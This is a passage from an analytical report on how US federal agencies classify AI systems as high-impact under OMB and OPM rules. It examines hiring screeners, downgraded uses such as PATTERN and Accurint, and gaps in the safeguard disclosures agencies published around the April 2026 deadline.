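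An agency could also read the memo more loosely. In the same part, OPM allows an official to review how the AI derived a score "including in summary form", confirm that it matches the scoring plan, and certify the result. The agency could argue that an official who certified a summary of all 1,000 scores had met this condition. No human would then read the 900, and the agency would not apply the minimum practices to them.

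The stricter interpretation fits the text better, but it removes much of the time savings. At four minutes per application, reading 1,000 applications takes about 67 hours, and reading 100 takes less than seven. Agencies that adopt AI to hire faster will have a reason to prefer the looser interpretation.

OPM addresses a similar problem elsewhere in the memo. When AI checks a file before a job offer, the absence of a flag cannot replace an official's certification. For screening, OPM wants agencies to check accuracy by sampling, with particular attention to determinations that would remove an applicant. But a low rank doesn't formally remove anyone. The person in 101st place is still eligible and may never receive an adverse eligibility determination, for which the memo keeps a way to seek reconsideration. Requiring officials to read a random sample of the low-ranked applications would help,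 because it would at least show how often the tool ranks good candidates too low.

The memo also shows that a classification depends little on the software itself. Homeland Security listed its résumé screener as high-impact in 2025. Under OPM's reasoning, the department could move the same tool to a lower class without changing its code if it documented an independent review by its staff.

### The case for the memo and the objections to it

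OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, defended the memo in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Starr argues that the incentives discourage HR employees from trying AI, because they risk accusations of misuse while other parts of the agency benefit from faster hiring. OPM had talked to agencies and found that they were "overly cautious" and often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

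Starr has a point about the easier cases. Requiring an impact assessment every time someone uses AI to draft a job announcement would waste effort. The example in the post is also reasonable. When an official checks whether an applicant meets the minimum qualifications, AI that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé does not become the basis for the decision if the official considers the whole application.

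The argument is weaker for screening and ranking. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening, so an agency that treated it as high-impact by default was applying the presumption as intended. Starr gives no figures on how many agencies were too cautious or how much time the safeguards added to hiring. Kupor reminds agencies in his own memo that a high-impact designation doesn't prohibit them from adopting a tool.

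FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. Anex-Ries thought the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions, but worried that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" without an agency classing it as high-impact. One of Anex-Ries's examples was the evaluation of applicants, where AI can assess, summarize and recommend people, and so clearly affect who gets the job, without being subject to the minimum practices.

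Two other critics had objected to the definition itself months before the memo appeared. In April 2026, Wirtschafter, the Brookings analyst, told FedScoop that many agencies had justified a lower classification by saying a use was not the principal basis for a decision. "To me, that's extremely narrow as a definition," Wirtschafter said.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, thought the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. High-impact systems often inform a person's decision, and it can be very hard to tell whether the AI was a principal basis for it. Friedler suggested a simpler question: "Is it part of the decision-making process?"

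This question is much easier to answer. The ranking tool and the fraud flag are plainly part of the process, and an outsider could verify that from a description of the workflow without knowing what an official was thinking. Friedler's criticism applies just as much to the Biden-era definitions, which used the same phrase.

The drawback is that this test is broad. Starr's résumé highlighter is also part of the decision-making process, and so is a search engine that finds the applicant's file. If all of these needed the full set of safeguards, agencies would spend a lot of effort on tools that rarely do harm, and some agencies would probably stop reporting them. Young's old trigger for the presumption, whether the AI "significantly influences" the outcome, falls between the two tests. It would cover the ranking tool but probably not the search engine, though applying it still takes some judgment.

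The dispute is mainly about whether "basis" means what justifies a decision or what influences it. OPM considers the record the basis for a choice if an official can defend the choice from the record. For the critics, a tool that changes who gets hired matters even if every hire is defensible. Both readings fit the definition's wording, but the minimum practices exist to catch harmful effects, and a tool can have those even if someone can later justify the decision well.

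### How independent the review is

OPM's approach works only if officials form their own judgment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were similarly qualified, two of them White and two from another racial group, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants first chose without help and then with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favored one group.

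Without AI advice, participants favored White and non-White candidates for high-status jobs about equally often. When the AI recommended only candidates from one group for these jobs, participants favored that group about 90% of the time, whether it was White or non-White. When the AI's bias was more moderate, participants' choices closely matched its recommendations, with no significant difference between the two. Even participants who rated the advice as poor shifted toward it in some conditions.

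This complicates a test based on justification. The participants had every résumé, and because the four main candidates were similarly qualified, they could have defended any of their choices from the record. The AI still largely determined those choices. OPM's requirement that an official would reach the same result from the source documents is meant to prevent this, but a reviewer couldn't tell from one completed file whether it had been met.

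The experiment probably exaggerates what would happen in a federal HR office. The participants had little at stake, and they lost nothing by following the AI when the candidates were so similar. Among the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fit their work. Three of the nine had a similar design, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes judges who followed a risk tool's recommendations only 70% of the time.

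Experts with enough time may therefore review AI advice quite well, but the problem is a lack of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Government Executive's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026) notes that the hiring memo came out after the government had lost thousands of workers the year before.

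Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said at a conference in October that the government would struggle to keep a human in the loop because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was talking about AI agents and IT tools, not hiring, and wanted them to run alone only with minimal privileges and strong network controls. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop. Rojas's remark does show that independent review depends on staff an agency may not have, but it isn't evidence that HR staff have stopped reading applications.

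Agencies could check whether officials actually review the AI's recommendations. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests looking for officials who never override the AI, or who approve its recommendations faster than anyone could read the files. These checks would catch rubber-stamping among the 100 applications that officials opened, but would not cover the other 900.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of 4 million job applications to 150 employers, all screened by one vendor's AI. The tool labeled each application "recommend" or "do not recommend". Pooled across all jobs, the labels showed no adverse impact by race under the four-fifths rule, which requires each group's recommendation rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's. But 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for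 positions where the tool failed that test for their group. An agency would need to test its tool on each kind of job to find such a pattern, and pre-deployment testing is one of the practices it may skip once it decides that the tool isn't high-impact.

Kupor responds that a lower classification "changes nothing else", since agencies must still follow the ordinary rules on job-related selection, veterans' preference, privacy and disability access. Those rules are changing too. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In 2026, OPM removed references to these guidelines from its hiring regulations after a Justice Department opinion concluded that the guidelines were unlawful.

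Under OPM's reasoning, an agency must treat the tool as high-impact again if its officials stop reading the applications. OPM says it will look at AI-assisted hiring when it oversees agencies' delegated examining work, which might reveal such cases. Neither OPM's memo nor M-25-21 requires an agency to publish how many applications its officials read.

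## Downgrades between 2024 and 2025 and the reasons agencies gave

M-25-21 replaced the 2024 labels, so every agency had to reconsider its classifications for the 2025 inventory. Das and colleagues traced individual systems from one year to the next and found that agencies kept most of their risky uses in the top class but moved about one in six out of it. Agencies rarely gave system-specific reasons for these moves.

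### Matching entries without stable IDs

Without usable IDs, Das and colleagues matched entries by their text, comparing only entries from the same agency.

The matching program first paired entries with identical titles, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and the word "AI". When several entries shared a title, it used the bureau's name to tell them apart. It also paired long titles when one began with the other, as when the National Archives added "(aka ArchiAI)" to the name of a search tool. These rules produced 1,162 pairs for 2024 and 2025, all but 36 of them from identical titles alone.

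For the remaining entries, the program scored every possible pair from 0 to 1. The title counted for 72% of the score, the description for 20% and the bureau for 8%. Two entries from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) illustrate the title score: "Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions" from 2024 and "Structuring Notice of Concern Data" from 2025.

- The titles are 38 and 34 characters long and have 24 characters in matching runs, so their character similarity is 2 × 24 ÷ 72, or 0.67.
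- They share three of the seven different words that appear in either title, or 0.43.
- They share three of the five words in the shorter title, or 0.60.

The formula weights these at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, which gives a title score of 0.57. If the bureau names matched exactly, the pair would score 0.49 overall even if the descriptions had nothing in common.

Two old entries can both score highly against the same new one, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning items one to one. It picks the set of pairs with the highest total score, even if some entries aren't paired with their best match.

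A pair then went to human review if it scored at least 0.48 overall and at least 0.50 on the title, or somewhat less on the title with a similar enough description. The HHS pair would meet these criteria. The first author reviewed 186 pairs and accepted 170, including the pair "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which scored 0.51. He or she rejected the pair "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48. The accepted pairs brought the total to 1,332.

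Nobody has a verified list of correct matches, so the error rate is unknown. The researchers could follow 150 uses from 2023 through 2024 to 2025, which gives a partial check on their direct matches from 2023 to 2025. The direct match agreed for 143 uses, disagreed for one and was missing for six. This is reassuring, but both routes relied on much the same text and could repeat the same mistakes.

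Missing pairs are probably a bigger problem than false ones. Agencies reported 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in 2024, and Das and colleagues matched 272 of them to 2025 entries. Retirement alone should not explain the other 79, because OMB told agencies to list a retired use for one more year. Agencies may have renamed, merged, split, withheld or dropped them. The Justice Department combined some 2024 entries when several of its offices used the same commercial tool for the same purpose. If those offices later list the tool separately, one-to-one matching cannot track the split.

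The method may be especially likely to miss downgrades, since an agency that narrows a tool's purpose has a good reason to rename it. The 44 identified downgrades are 12.5% of the 351 risky uses. If agencies had also downgraded all 79 unmatched uses, which is unlikely, the share would be 35%.

### How the classifications changed

Das and colleagues give the full set of moves in an appendix:

| 2024 label | Matched uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact but determined not | Not high-impact | Blank |
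|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting | 102 | 78 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety-impacting | 17 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 153 | 139 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Neither | 1,045 | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |
| Blank or other | 15 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Of the 272 uses that agencies labeled risky in 2024, they labeled 228 (83.8%) "high-impact" in 2025, 16 "presumed high-impact but determined not", and 28 "not high-impact".

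Some uses also moved in the other direction. Of the 1,045 that had been classified as neither rights- nor safety-impacting, 13 became high-impact, which brought them under the minimum practices for the first time. Another 44 became presumed high-impact but determined not to be, which requires an explanation but no safeguards, and 902 became not high-impact.

The remaining 86 had no classification in 2025. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that some agencies, including the Department of Commerce, left the category out of their inventories. This may account for many of the missing classifications.

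Agencies upgraded 13 uses but downgraded more than three times as many, even though they had about four times as many lower-risk uses to upgrade as risky uses to downgrade. If careless officials had relabeled 2% of each group at random, they would have downgraded about five uses and upgraded about 21. Careless relabeling at the same rate in both groups therefore can't explain the pattern.

The change in OMB's rules might explain some of the downgrades. OMB's presumption was broader and harder to rebut in 2024, so some of that year's labels may have been defaults that nobody had examined closely. The Justice Department wrote in its notes on the 2024 inventory that it had applied OMB's presumptions and would reassess its classifications as uses and policies changed.

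Retirement could also explain some downgrades. Agencies had retired 80 of the 584 matched uses that were deployed in 2024, and an official might see no point in labeling an unused tool high-impact. Das and colleagues tabulated retirements and classifications separately, so their tables don't show how many of the 44 downgraded uses were still running.

A classification that stayed the same may also be wrong. In early 2025, Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, argued that some Homeland Security systems clearly affected people's rights, even though the department had classed them as neither rights- nor safety-impacting. If an agency made such a mistake in 2024 and repeated it in 2025, the system would be among the 902 whose classification did not change.

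### The written justifications

The 2025 file has 110 entries in the class "presumed high-impact but determined not", and 109 of them include a justification. Only 16 of the 110 are known downgrades, meaning they match a use that an agency had labeled risky in 2024. Another 45 match a 2024 use with some other label or none, and 49 have no match.

Das and colleagues read all 109 justifications and identified four ways agencies argued that a use was not high-impact. They don't report how many justifications took each approach.

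Some agencies gave the definition itself as their reason. All 32 Justice Department entries in this class used the same sentence, which begins "Does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis for decisions" and continues through the rest of OMB's test. It miscites the memorandum as "OMB-25-21". The sentence would fit any system the department wanted to put in this class, so readers can't use it to judge whether the decision was right.

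Others pointed to the people who use the output. Homeland Security wrote that results from one matching tool "can only be utilized for investigative leads" and could not determine an enforcement action. This is a real reason because it describes a limit on what staff may do. But the department didn't explain how analysts weigh a match, and a lead can still determine whom they investigate. Homeland Security also didn't apply this reasoning to every system. It described its Hurricane Score, which rated how likely noncitizens under supervision were to abscond, as "one of many factors" but still classed it as high-impact.

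A third approach was to describe the use narrowly. Customs and Border Protection justified its classification of facial matching at airline check-in by calling it "an option for travelers, not a requirement." That is relevant to how serious the effect is, because travelers can avoid the system, but it doesn't address what happens when the system fails to recognize someone who opts in.

The weakest justifications came from agencies that had not yet made a decision. Several Department of Energy entries read "In development stage and impact has not been determined." This contradicts their classification, which means that the agency has made a determination. Under the rule as OPM restated it, these entries should have stayed high-impact until someone decided otherwise. The mistake does little harm while a tool is in development, but it could do more if nobody reviews the label before deployment.

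The 109 justifications contain only 69 distinct texts. Das and colleagues suggest that many agencies may have assessed broad types of use rather than individual ones. But most of the repetition comes from the Justice Department, whose 32 entries share one text. The other 77 justifications contain at least 68 distinct texts.

Agencies can give the same reason in justifications that count as different texts. HHS, for example, described two of its tools as "narrowly focused on extracting key data points", one from scanned notices and the other from unstructured narratives.

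Homeland Security used a similar argument for ELITE, a tool from the data analytics company Palantir that produces leads for the department. According to FedScoop, the department said the tool's outputs are "limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions. But an address alone could be the main reason officers go to one house and not another. To justify the classification, the department would need to describe how officers choose where to go and what they check before going.

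### Downgrades that need no reason

OMB requires agencies to justify a "not high-impact" label in writing only if the use is on its list of uses presumed to be high-impact. If an official decides that a system isn't on the list, the agency doesn't have to explain the label, even if it called the same system rights-impacting a year earlier.

An agency that moves a system from the top class to the bottom makes a bigger claim than one that stops at the middle class, so it should have to explain more, but it has to explain less. The circular wording of the presumption makes it easier to move a system straight to the bottom class. An official who thinks a tool is not a principal basis can conclude either that the agency has rebutted the presumption or that the presumption never applied, and only the first conclusion requires a written reason.

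Agencies moved 28 uses straight to the lowest class, a change they did not have to explain. They volunteered a reason for ten and gave none for the other 18, including every such use at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The most serious 2024 label, both rights- and safety-impacting, had applied to 153 uses. Agencies kept 139 of these in the top class and moved the other 14 directly to the lowest, so they did not have to explain any of the downgrades in this group.

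In 2024, the VA classed two entries for Vivid ultrasound machines, Vivid iq and Vivid E80/E90/E95, as rights- and safety-impacting. In 2025, it reported the same output for both but classed Vivid iq as high-impact and moved the other entry to the lowest class, without explaining the difference. The medically relevant functions of medical devices are on OMB's list. Unless clinicians rely on the two products differently or the VA was phasing one out, at least one of the 2025 classifications is wrong.

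HHS moved two tools for health workforce programs to the lowest class in the same way, FedScoop reported. One would use generative AI to read scholarship essays and "do the first cut at scoring". The other would review documents that determine whether a site is eligible to employ members of the programs. Neither tool was in use yet. At least the essay tool needed an explanation, because access to education is part of the definition of high-impact AI and a first cut at scoring could determine which applications get serious attention. HHS could argue that a scholarship is not a "critical" federal benefit, the term in OMB's list.

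Agencies continued to reclassify systems after they first posted their 2025 inventories. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the EPA moved a records management system from high-impact to not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. If staff use Copilot for ordinary office work, the original high-impact label was probably too cautious.

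Homeland Security's revision in July 2026 was less consistent. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department moved Customs and Border Protection's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool from "high-impact" to "presumed high-impact but determined not" without giving the required justification. It did give one for the Consular Consolidated Database, describing it as an advanced search function for visa applicants' data, but left out the facial recognition that immigration officers use to look for fraud. The department also upgraded one tool, the Transportation Security Administration's Answer Engine screening system.

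OMB's rules don't require a written justification for every downgrade, but Tom Bowman, a policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that a written justification was "the minimum standard every downgrade should meet".

### LexisNexis Accurint

Accurint is a commercial service for searching public records and locating people. The Justice Department classified it as rights-impacting in 2024, then as presumed high-impact but determined not to be in 2025. The department described the tool's outputs identically in both years and justified the lower classification with its stock sentence. It had left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, and after the downgrade it no longer had to answer that question.

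The department may have had a good argument for the downgrade. If investigators use Accurint to find an old address and then verify it before acting on it, the search result is only a starting point. The 2024 label could also have come from OMB's broader presumption, in which case the 2025 decision may have been the first time anyone assessed the tool individually.

The stock sentence supports neither explanation. "Principal basis" was part of the definition in both years, and the department reported no change in what the tool produces. Staff may have changed how they use the results, or the department may have changed how it reads the rules, but a reader can't tell which.

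A short reason can be useful. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that, in the same inventory, the Justice Department described matches from Clearview AI, a facial recognition service that the US Marshals use, as only investigative leads that staff must corroborate before acting. An auditor could check whether the Marshals follow that rule, but nobody could check the sentence about Accurint in the same way. The Accurint entry is therefore good evidence that a reason is missing, but weak evidence that the classification is wrong.

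### PATTERN

Federal law provides more basis for judging the case of PATTERN, the recidivism score that the Office of Justice Programs classed as high-impact and the Bureau of Prisons did not.

Consultants for the Justice Department's research arm developed PATTERN because the First Step Act of 2018 required the department to build a system for assessing federal prisoners, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism* (2022). The opinion in *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), a federal court case in Virginia, says the system must rate every prisoner's risk of recidivism as minimum, low, medium or high.

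That class affects when people leave prison. Under the act, eligible prisoners earn time credits by completing programs and other activities. They can generally use those credits to move earlier to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release only if their risk level is minimum or low. Two prisoners with the same credits can have different release dates because one scored as low risk and the other as medium.

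This makes it hard to argue that the score isn't a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect. OMB's list also names determinations about recidivism and supervised release. A risk level that can block early release is surely *a* principal basis, even if, as the Bureau of Prisons could reply, a prisoner's offense and participation in programs matter too. On this evidence, the Bureau of Prisons under-classified PATTERN.

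The downgrade matters more because PATTERN's errors differ by race. When the Department of Justice revalidated PATTERN, it found the system accurate across the five racial and ethnic groups it analyzed, but also found that the general recidivism tools overpredicted the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to White prisoners. The First Step Act requires the department to review and validate the system regardless of its class in the inventory, but the lower class removes OMB's separate requirements, such as operator training and a chance to appeal.

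The other PATTERN entry's class is easier to defend, but the entry has other problems. The Office of Justice Programs listed the tool as agentic AI, a term for systems that carry out tasks with some independence, but a risk score does not need to act independently. The office also said the tool's use began in July 2025, although the National Institute of Justice had published a review of PATTERN version 1.3 in April 2022. The entry may describe a newer version or a related project, or someone may have filled in the form incorrectly.

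### The family-separation tool

HHS gave a specific reason for its best-known downgrade, which involved a tool built with Palantir for the Office of Refugee Resettlement. The office cares for children who arrive in the country without a parent or are separated from one. HHS classed the tool as safety-impacting in 2024, and as presumed high-impact but determined not to be in 2025.

When border officers separate a child from a parent or legal guardian, Customs and Border Protection must send the office information about the adult and the reason for the separation. This process began in November 2024 under the *Ms. L. v. ICE* settlement. The information arrives as free text, sometimes with required details missing, and HHS admits that the office used to track it "manually and inconsistently". The AI extracts the details into searchable fields and checks for missing ones so that staff can request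 them sooner.

HHS said the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and that its outputs are not a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect. Quinn Anex-Ries, the analyst who had worried about OPM's hiring memo, told FedScoop that the margin of error for such a tool was "extremely low" and that HHS might be reading the definition opportunistically to avoid safeguards.

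HHS could be right about the extraction. Copying a parent's name from a notice into a database doesn't decide anything, and staff can check the entry against the notice. If they do so before contacting a parent or deciding anything about a child, they are acting on the notice itself. The old process was poor, so the tool may well help separated families.

The argument is weaker for the completeness check. Suppose the office receives 100 notices and ten lack a parent's contact details. If the tool catches eight, staff will follow up on those. The other two will look complete, and unless someone reads them, nobody will ask for the missing details. The tool's output would then be the main reason for leaving those two cases alone, and the delay could affect whether a child can speak to a parent. The tool could still be high-impact even if it improved on the old process, for example because staff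 working by hand would have missed five of the ten.

HHS's lower classification is therefore defensible if staff read the notices that the tool marks as complete, or at least a regular sample of them, but not if they rely on the tool to identify which families need a follow-up. In its published reason, HHS describes the extraction but not what staff do when the tool finds nothing missing.

The same office's Notice of Concern tool, the one in the matching example, processes reports of worries about the safety of children who have left the office's care. Hundreds of these notices arrive each day, and HHS says the team reviewing them is short of staff. The 2024 entry described a safety-impacting tool that would help with the backlog and recommend which notices to handle first. The similar 2025 entry, which HHS classed as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, mentions only extracting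 data and checking completeness.

FedScoop could not confirm that the two entries describe the same system. If they do, and HHS removed the priority recommendations, which were the riskiest function, it had a good reason to lower the risk classification. If the tool still influences which notices staff read first, only the description has changed, and staff could leave a report about a child in danger until last.

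## Safeguards, blank fields and the April 2026 deadline

HHS does not have to tell the public whether it tested the Notice of Concern tool or trained the staff who use it, because OMB's nine safeguard questions apply only to deployed high-impact uses. When an agency gives a use a lower classification, the public therefore also loses answers that might show whether that classification is right.

### What a lower class removes from the record

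Based on the percentages Das and colleagues report, agencies had to answer the safeguard questions for about 227 of the 3,611 entries in the 2025 inventory, or one in sixteen. The agencies did not list the other 218 or so high-impact uses as deployed.

Limiting the questions this way is reasonable in principle, since nobody needs to know the appeals process for a tool that books meeting rooms. But if an agency has wrongly put a risky tool in the lowest class, an outsider would need to know how the tool's errors affect people to show the mistake. Agencies describe those effects in the field on potential impacts, which is one of the nine.

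The entry for the Hurricane Score, the absconding-risk tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shows how much this field can reveal. In DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ICE wrote that an inaccurate score might lead to "stricter or more lenient compliance or technology requirements" for a person. This is close to an admission that the score significantly affects people's liberty. If ICE had classed the score as not high-impact, it would not have had to write that sentence, and readers would have had only the much milder description of the tool's outputs, where ICE wrote that officers may consider the score "along with many other factors".

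When an agency puts a tool in a lower risk class, it also no longer has to assess the tool's impact, so an auditor who later asks for the assessment may find that nobody wrote one.

Some clues remain in the fields that agencies fill in for every use, which revealed the disagreement over PATTERN. The 2024 questionnaire provided more clues, at least for uses that agencies had labeled risky. It asked whether the AI could act without direct human involvement in a way that could significantly affect rights or safety, and whether it significantly influenced decisions that could harm particular people. Both questions bear directly on the "principal basis" test, but OMB dropped them in 2025.

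### Blank answers in the 2025 file

Das and colleagues found that agencies had left even the required question about potential impacts blank for 102 (44.9%) of the deployed high-impact uses. The VA accounted for 94 of the 102.

That percentage is already out of date. FedScoop reported that the VA uploaded a new version of its inventory around the April 2026 deadline, with all nine safeguard fields filled in for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It had moved another four out of deployment. Those add up to exactly 94, so the VA had apparently left the question blank for every deployed high-impact use, then dealt with all of them at once. The compiled file that Das and colleagues studied did not include the new answers. If nothing else had changed, adding them would cut the share of blanks from 44.9% to about 4%.

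Agencies also reported established operator training for only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses, or about 41, most of them at Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration. The VA left the training question blank for every use, and excluding it would raise the share to about 31%. The Justice Department answered that training was in progress for all of its uses.

In January 2026, agencies could legitimately answer "in progress" because, as Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up* points out, they could keep running high-impact systems until the April deadline while they worked on the safeguards. The article describes concerns that the FBI was deploying high-impact systems faster than it was documenting them. This was a warning sign, but it could be a breach of the rules only after the deadline.

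A filled field can also contain very little. For its résumé screener, Homeland Security wrote that potential impacts "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment", although the tool was already in use. For many of its entries, the Justice Department answered every safeguard question by saying the case owner had relied on the department's AI governance practices. Homeland Security was more candid about its Passenger Security Assessment Model, listing false positives, false negatives and possible bias against certain types of travelers. But it didn't explain who reviews a flagged traveler or how anyone would notice a missed threat. All three answers would look equally complete in a count of blank fields.

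### An answer that vanished

In its 2024 entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score, which rates patients using their health records, the VA listed the data behind the score, including medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and social history. It also named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as features of the model, and said that the use did not involve personally identifiable information. In 2025, the VA left all three answers blank.

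A change of class can't explain this loss, because agencies had to answer these questions for deployed uses in every class. It was part of a wider pattern at the VA, which answered the question about personal information for nearly all of its 2024 entries but for none of the 159 that needed an answer in 2025. How much the public learns about a system depends heavily on which department reports it. The Justice Department left the personal information question blank for every 2024 entry that required an answer, then answered it for every such entry in 2025.

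Sorelle Friedler, the former White House adviser, told FedScoop that the VA had described in 2024 how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses of AI, but that the 2025 file lacked the same detail. Friedler accepted that the VA might be taking just as much care without publishing the details, but had "a lot less confidence" that it was.

The record of impact assessments is even harder to follow over time. Of the 1,332 uses that Das and colleagues matched between 2024 and 2025, only 26 required an answer about an impact assessment in both years. Agencies answered both times for 17 of them and left the 2025 answer blank for the other nine. They filled in no answers that had been missing in 2024. The sample is too small to support many conclusions about the government as a whole, but no other uses in the two files can be compared this way.

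Das and colleagues point out that a safeguard answer can disappear for four reasons: OMB dropped the question, the agency changed the class, the agency left the field blank, or the use itself changed. All four look the same in the newest file, so a reader has to check the older file and the rules for both years to tell which one applies.

### The first deadline, in December 2024

M-24-10 had already required agencies to put safeguards in place for risky AI by December 1, 2024, or stop using it. Agencies did neither for most of the uses reported at the time. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) counted 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses, of which 206 (91%) had an extension of up to one year. This early count excludes the Justice Department. (The number of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 is also 227, by coincidence.)

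To get an extension, an agency had to apply to OMB by October 15 and explain why it couldn't comply in time, how it was reducing the risks in the meantime, and how it would put the full set of safeguards in place. OMB also considered whether switching the AI off would interrupt critical government services. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, for mitigating emerging risks and for impact assessments.

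OMB would not renew extensions, so the last ones would have expired by December 1, 2025. But M-25-21 replaced the old memorandum before then and gave agencies a new 365-day period, which ended on April 3, 2026. This was four months after the longest possible extension would have expired, and two years after agencies first learned of broadly similar requirements.

Vought did not include an extension procedure in M-25-21. In 2024, a late agency could keep both the tool and its risk label if it persuaded OMB to grant an extension. By 2026, it could keep the tool running only by obtaining a waiver or reclassifying the use so that it no longer needed safeguards.

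### What agencies did by April 3, 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The VA had the most work to do and, according to its inventory, finished most of it. It completed 90 entries, including those for tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved the other four uses to "pre-deployment" or "retired", where the safeguard questions no longer apply. The new status was accurate only if VA staff had stopped using those four tools.

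The Department of Labor came closest to describing what OMB had asked for. A spokesperson said the department had paused or discontinued any use that fell short of federal standards. Its new inventory had one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. But its previous inventory had no risk levels, so readers can't tell which uses the department stopped or whether it had classed them as high-impact.

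At other agencies, what spokespeople told FedScoop didn't fully match the files:

- NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails. Its inventory listed monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete.
- The State Department said it had not decommissioned any AI, but it had marked a high-impact pilot as retired. It gave no information about an appeal process for its other two high-impact uses.
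- The General Services Administration said it had not needed to terminate anything. Its inventory had no risk classes, so nobody could check.

Some of these mismatches could be clerical errors. NASA's is more serious because a use without an independent review does not comply, and NASA would have needed a waiver to keep running it.

The Department of Energy moved its two Copilot uses to the lowest class, which left it with no deployed use that needed safeguards. After the EPA reclassified its records management system, it still had one such use, which had not yet met all the requirements. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the new classes are wrong, because a deadline also gives an agency good reason to recheck labels it had applied too broadly.

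The Departments of Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West, a senior fellow at Brookings, didn't accept this as an excuse, since agencies had known the deadline for a year.

These departments may have complied despite their silence. Vought's deadline was for documenting the safeguards, and OMB told agencies to update their public inventories "as appropriate" to reflect compliance, without setting a date. But their silence left the public unable to tell which systems should have been switched off. One example is Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to photograph people and check their identity against biometric records. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported from the January inventory that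 the app's impact assessment and independent evaluation were unfinished, its operator training was still being developed, and it did not yet have an appropriate fail-safe. Homeland Security had until April 3 to finish that work, waive the missing requirements or stop using the app, but it did not publish an update until July.

### One waiver, possibly unnecessary

FedScoop described only one waiver in use, in which the Department of Energy waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned from past work. The department classed the tool as not high-impact, so it needed neither a review nor a waiver. Vought's definition of an agency also excludes government-owned laboratories run by contractors, such as Los Alamos, so the rules may not have bound the laboratory at all. The entry looks more like excess caution, or a leftover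 from an earlier classification, than an attempt to avoid a safeguard.

Most agencies did not mention waivers, although M-25-21 requires an agency with no active waivers or determinations to say so publicly. The requirement is meant to let readers distinguish an agency that has granted no waivers from one that hasn't published them.

### Homeland Security's July 2026 update

Homeland Security posted its revised inventory more than three months after the deadline. The inventory listed over 50 high-impact uses at various stages and, according to FedScoop, generally filled in the missing safeguard answers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted to know what had happened to those systems between April and July. The inventory doesn't show this, because its safeguard questions don't cover when the agency completed each step. The department could have completed every step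 by April 3 and posted late, or it could have run noncompliant systems for three months.

When Customs and Border Protection downgraded its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool without giving a justification, it also erased all the tool's safeguard answers. Tom Bowman, Anex-Ries's colleague, called this possibly the most troubling entry: "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." The agency may well have kept the safeguards themselves. OMB doesn't require the answers for tools in the lower class, but its instructions don't tell agencies to delete them. If the agency had left them in place, readers could have seen which safeguards the tool had when officials decided it didn't need them.

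ICE moved its License Plate Capture and Analysis tool back to a pilot without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard answers. Those answers had all read "in-progress", so little information was lost, but the change matters because pilots are exempt from the April 3 deadline. The tool had been operational since September 2025. If it had stayed operational and its safeguards were still unfinished on April 3, ICE would have had to stop using it or get a waiver.

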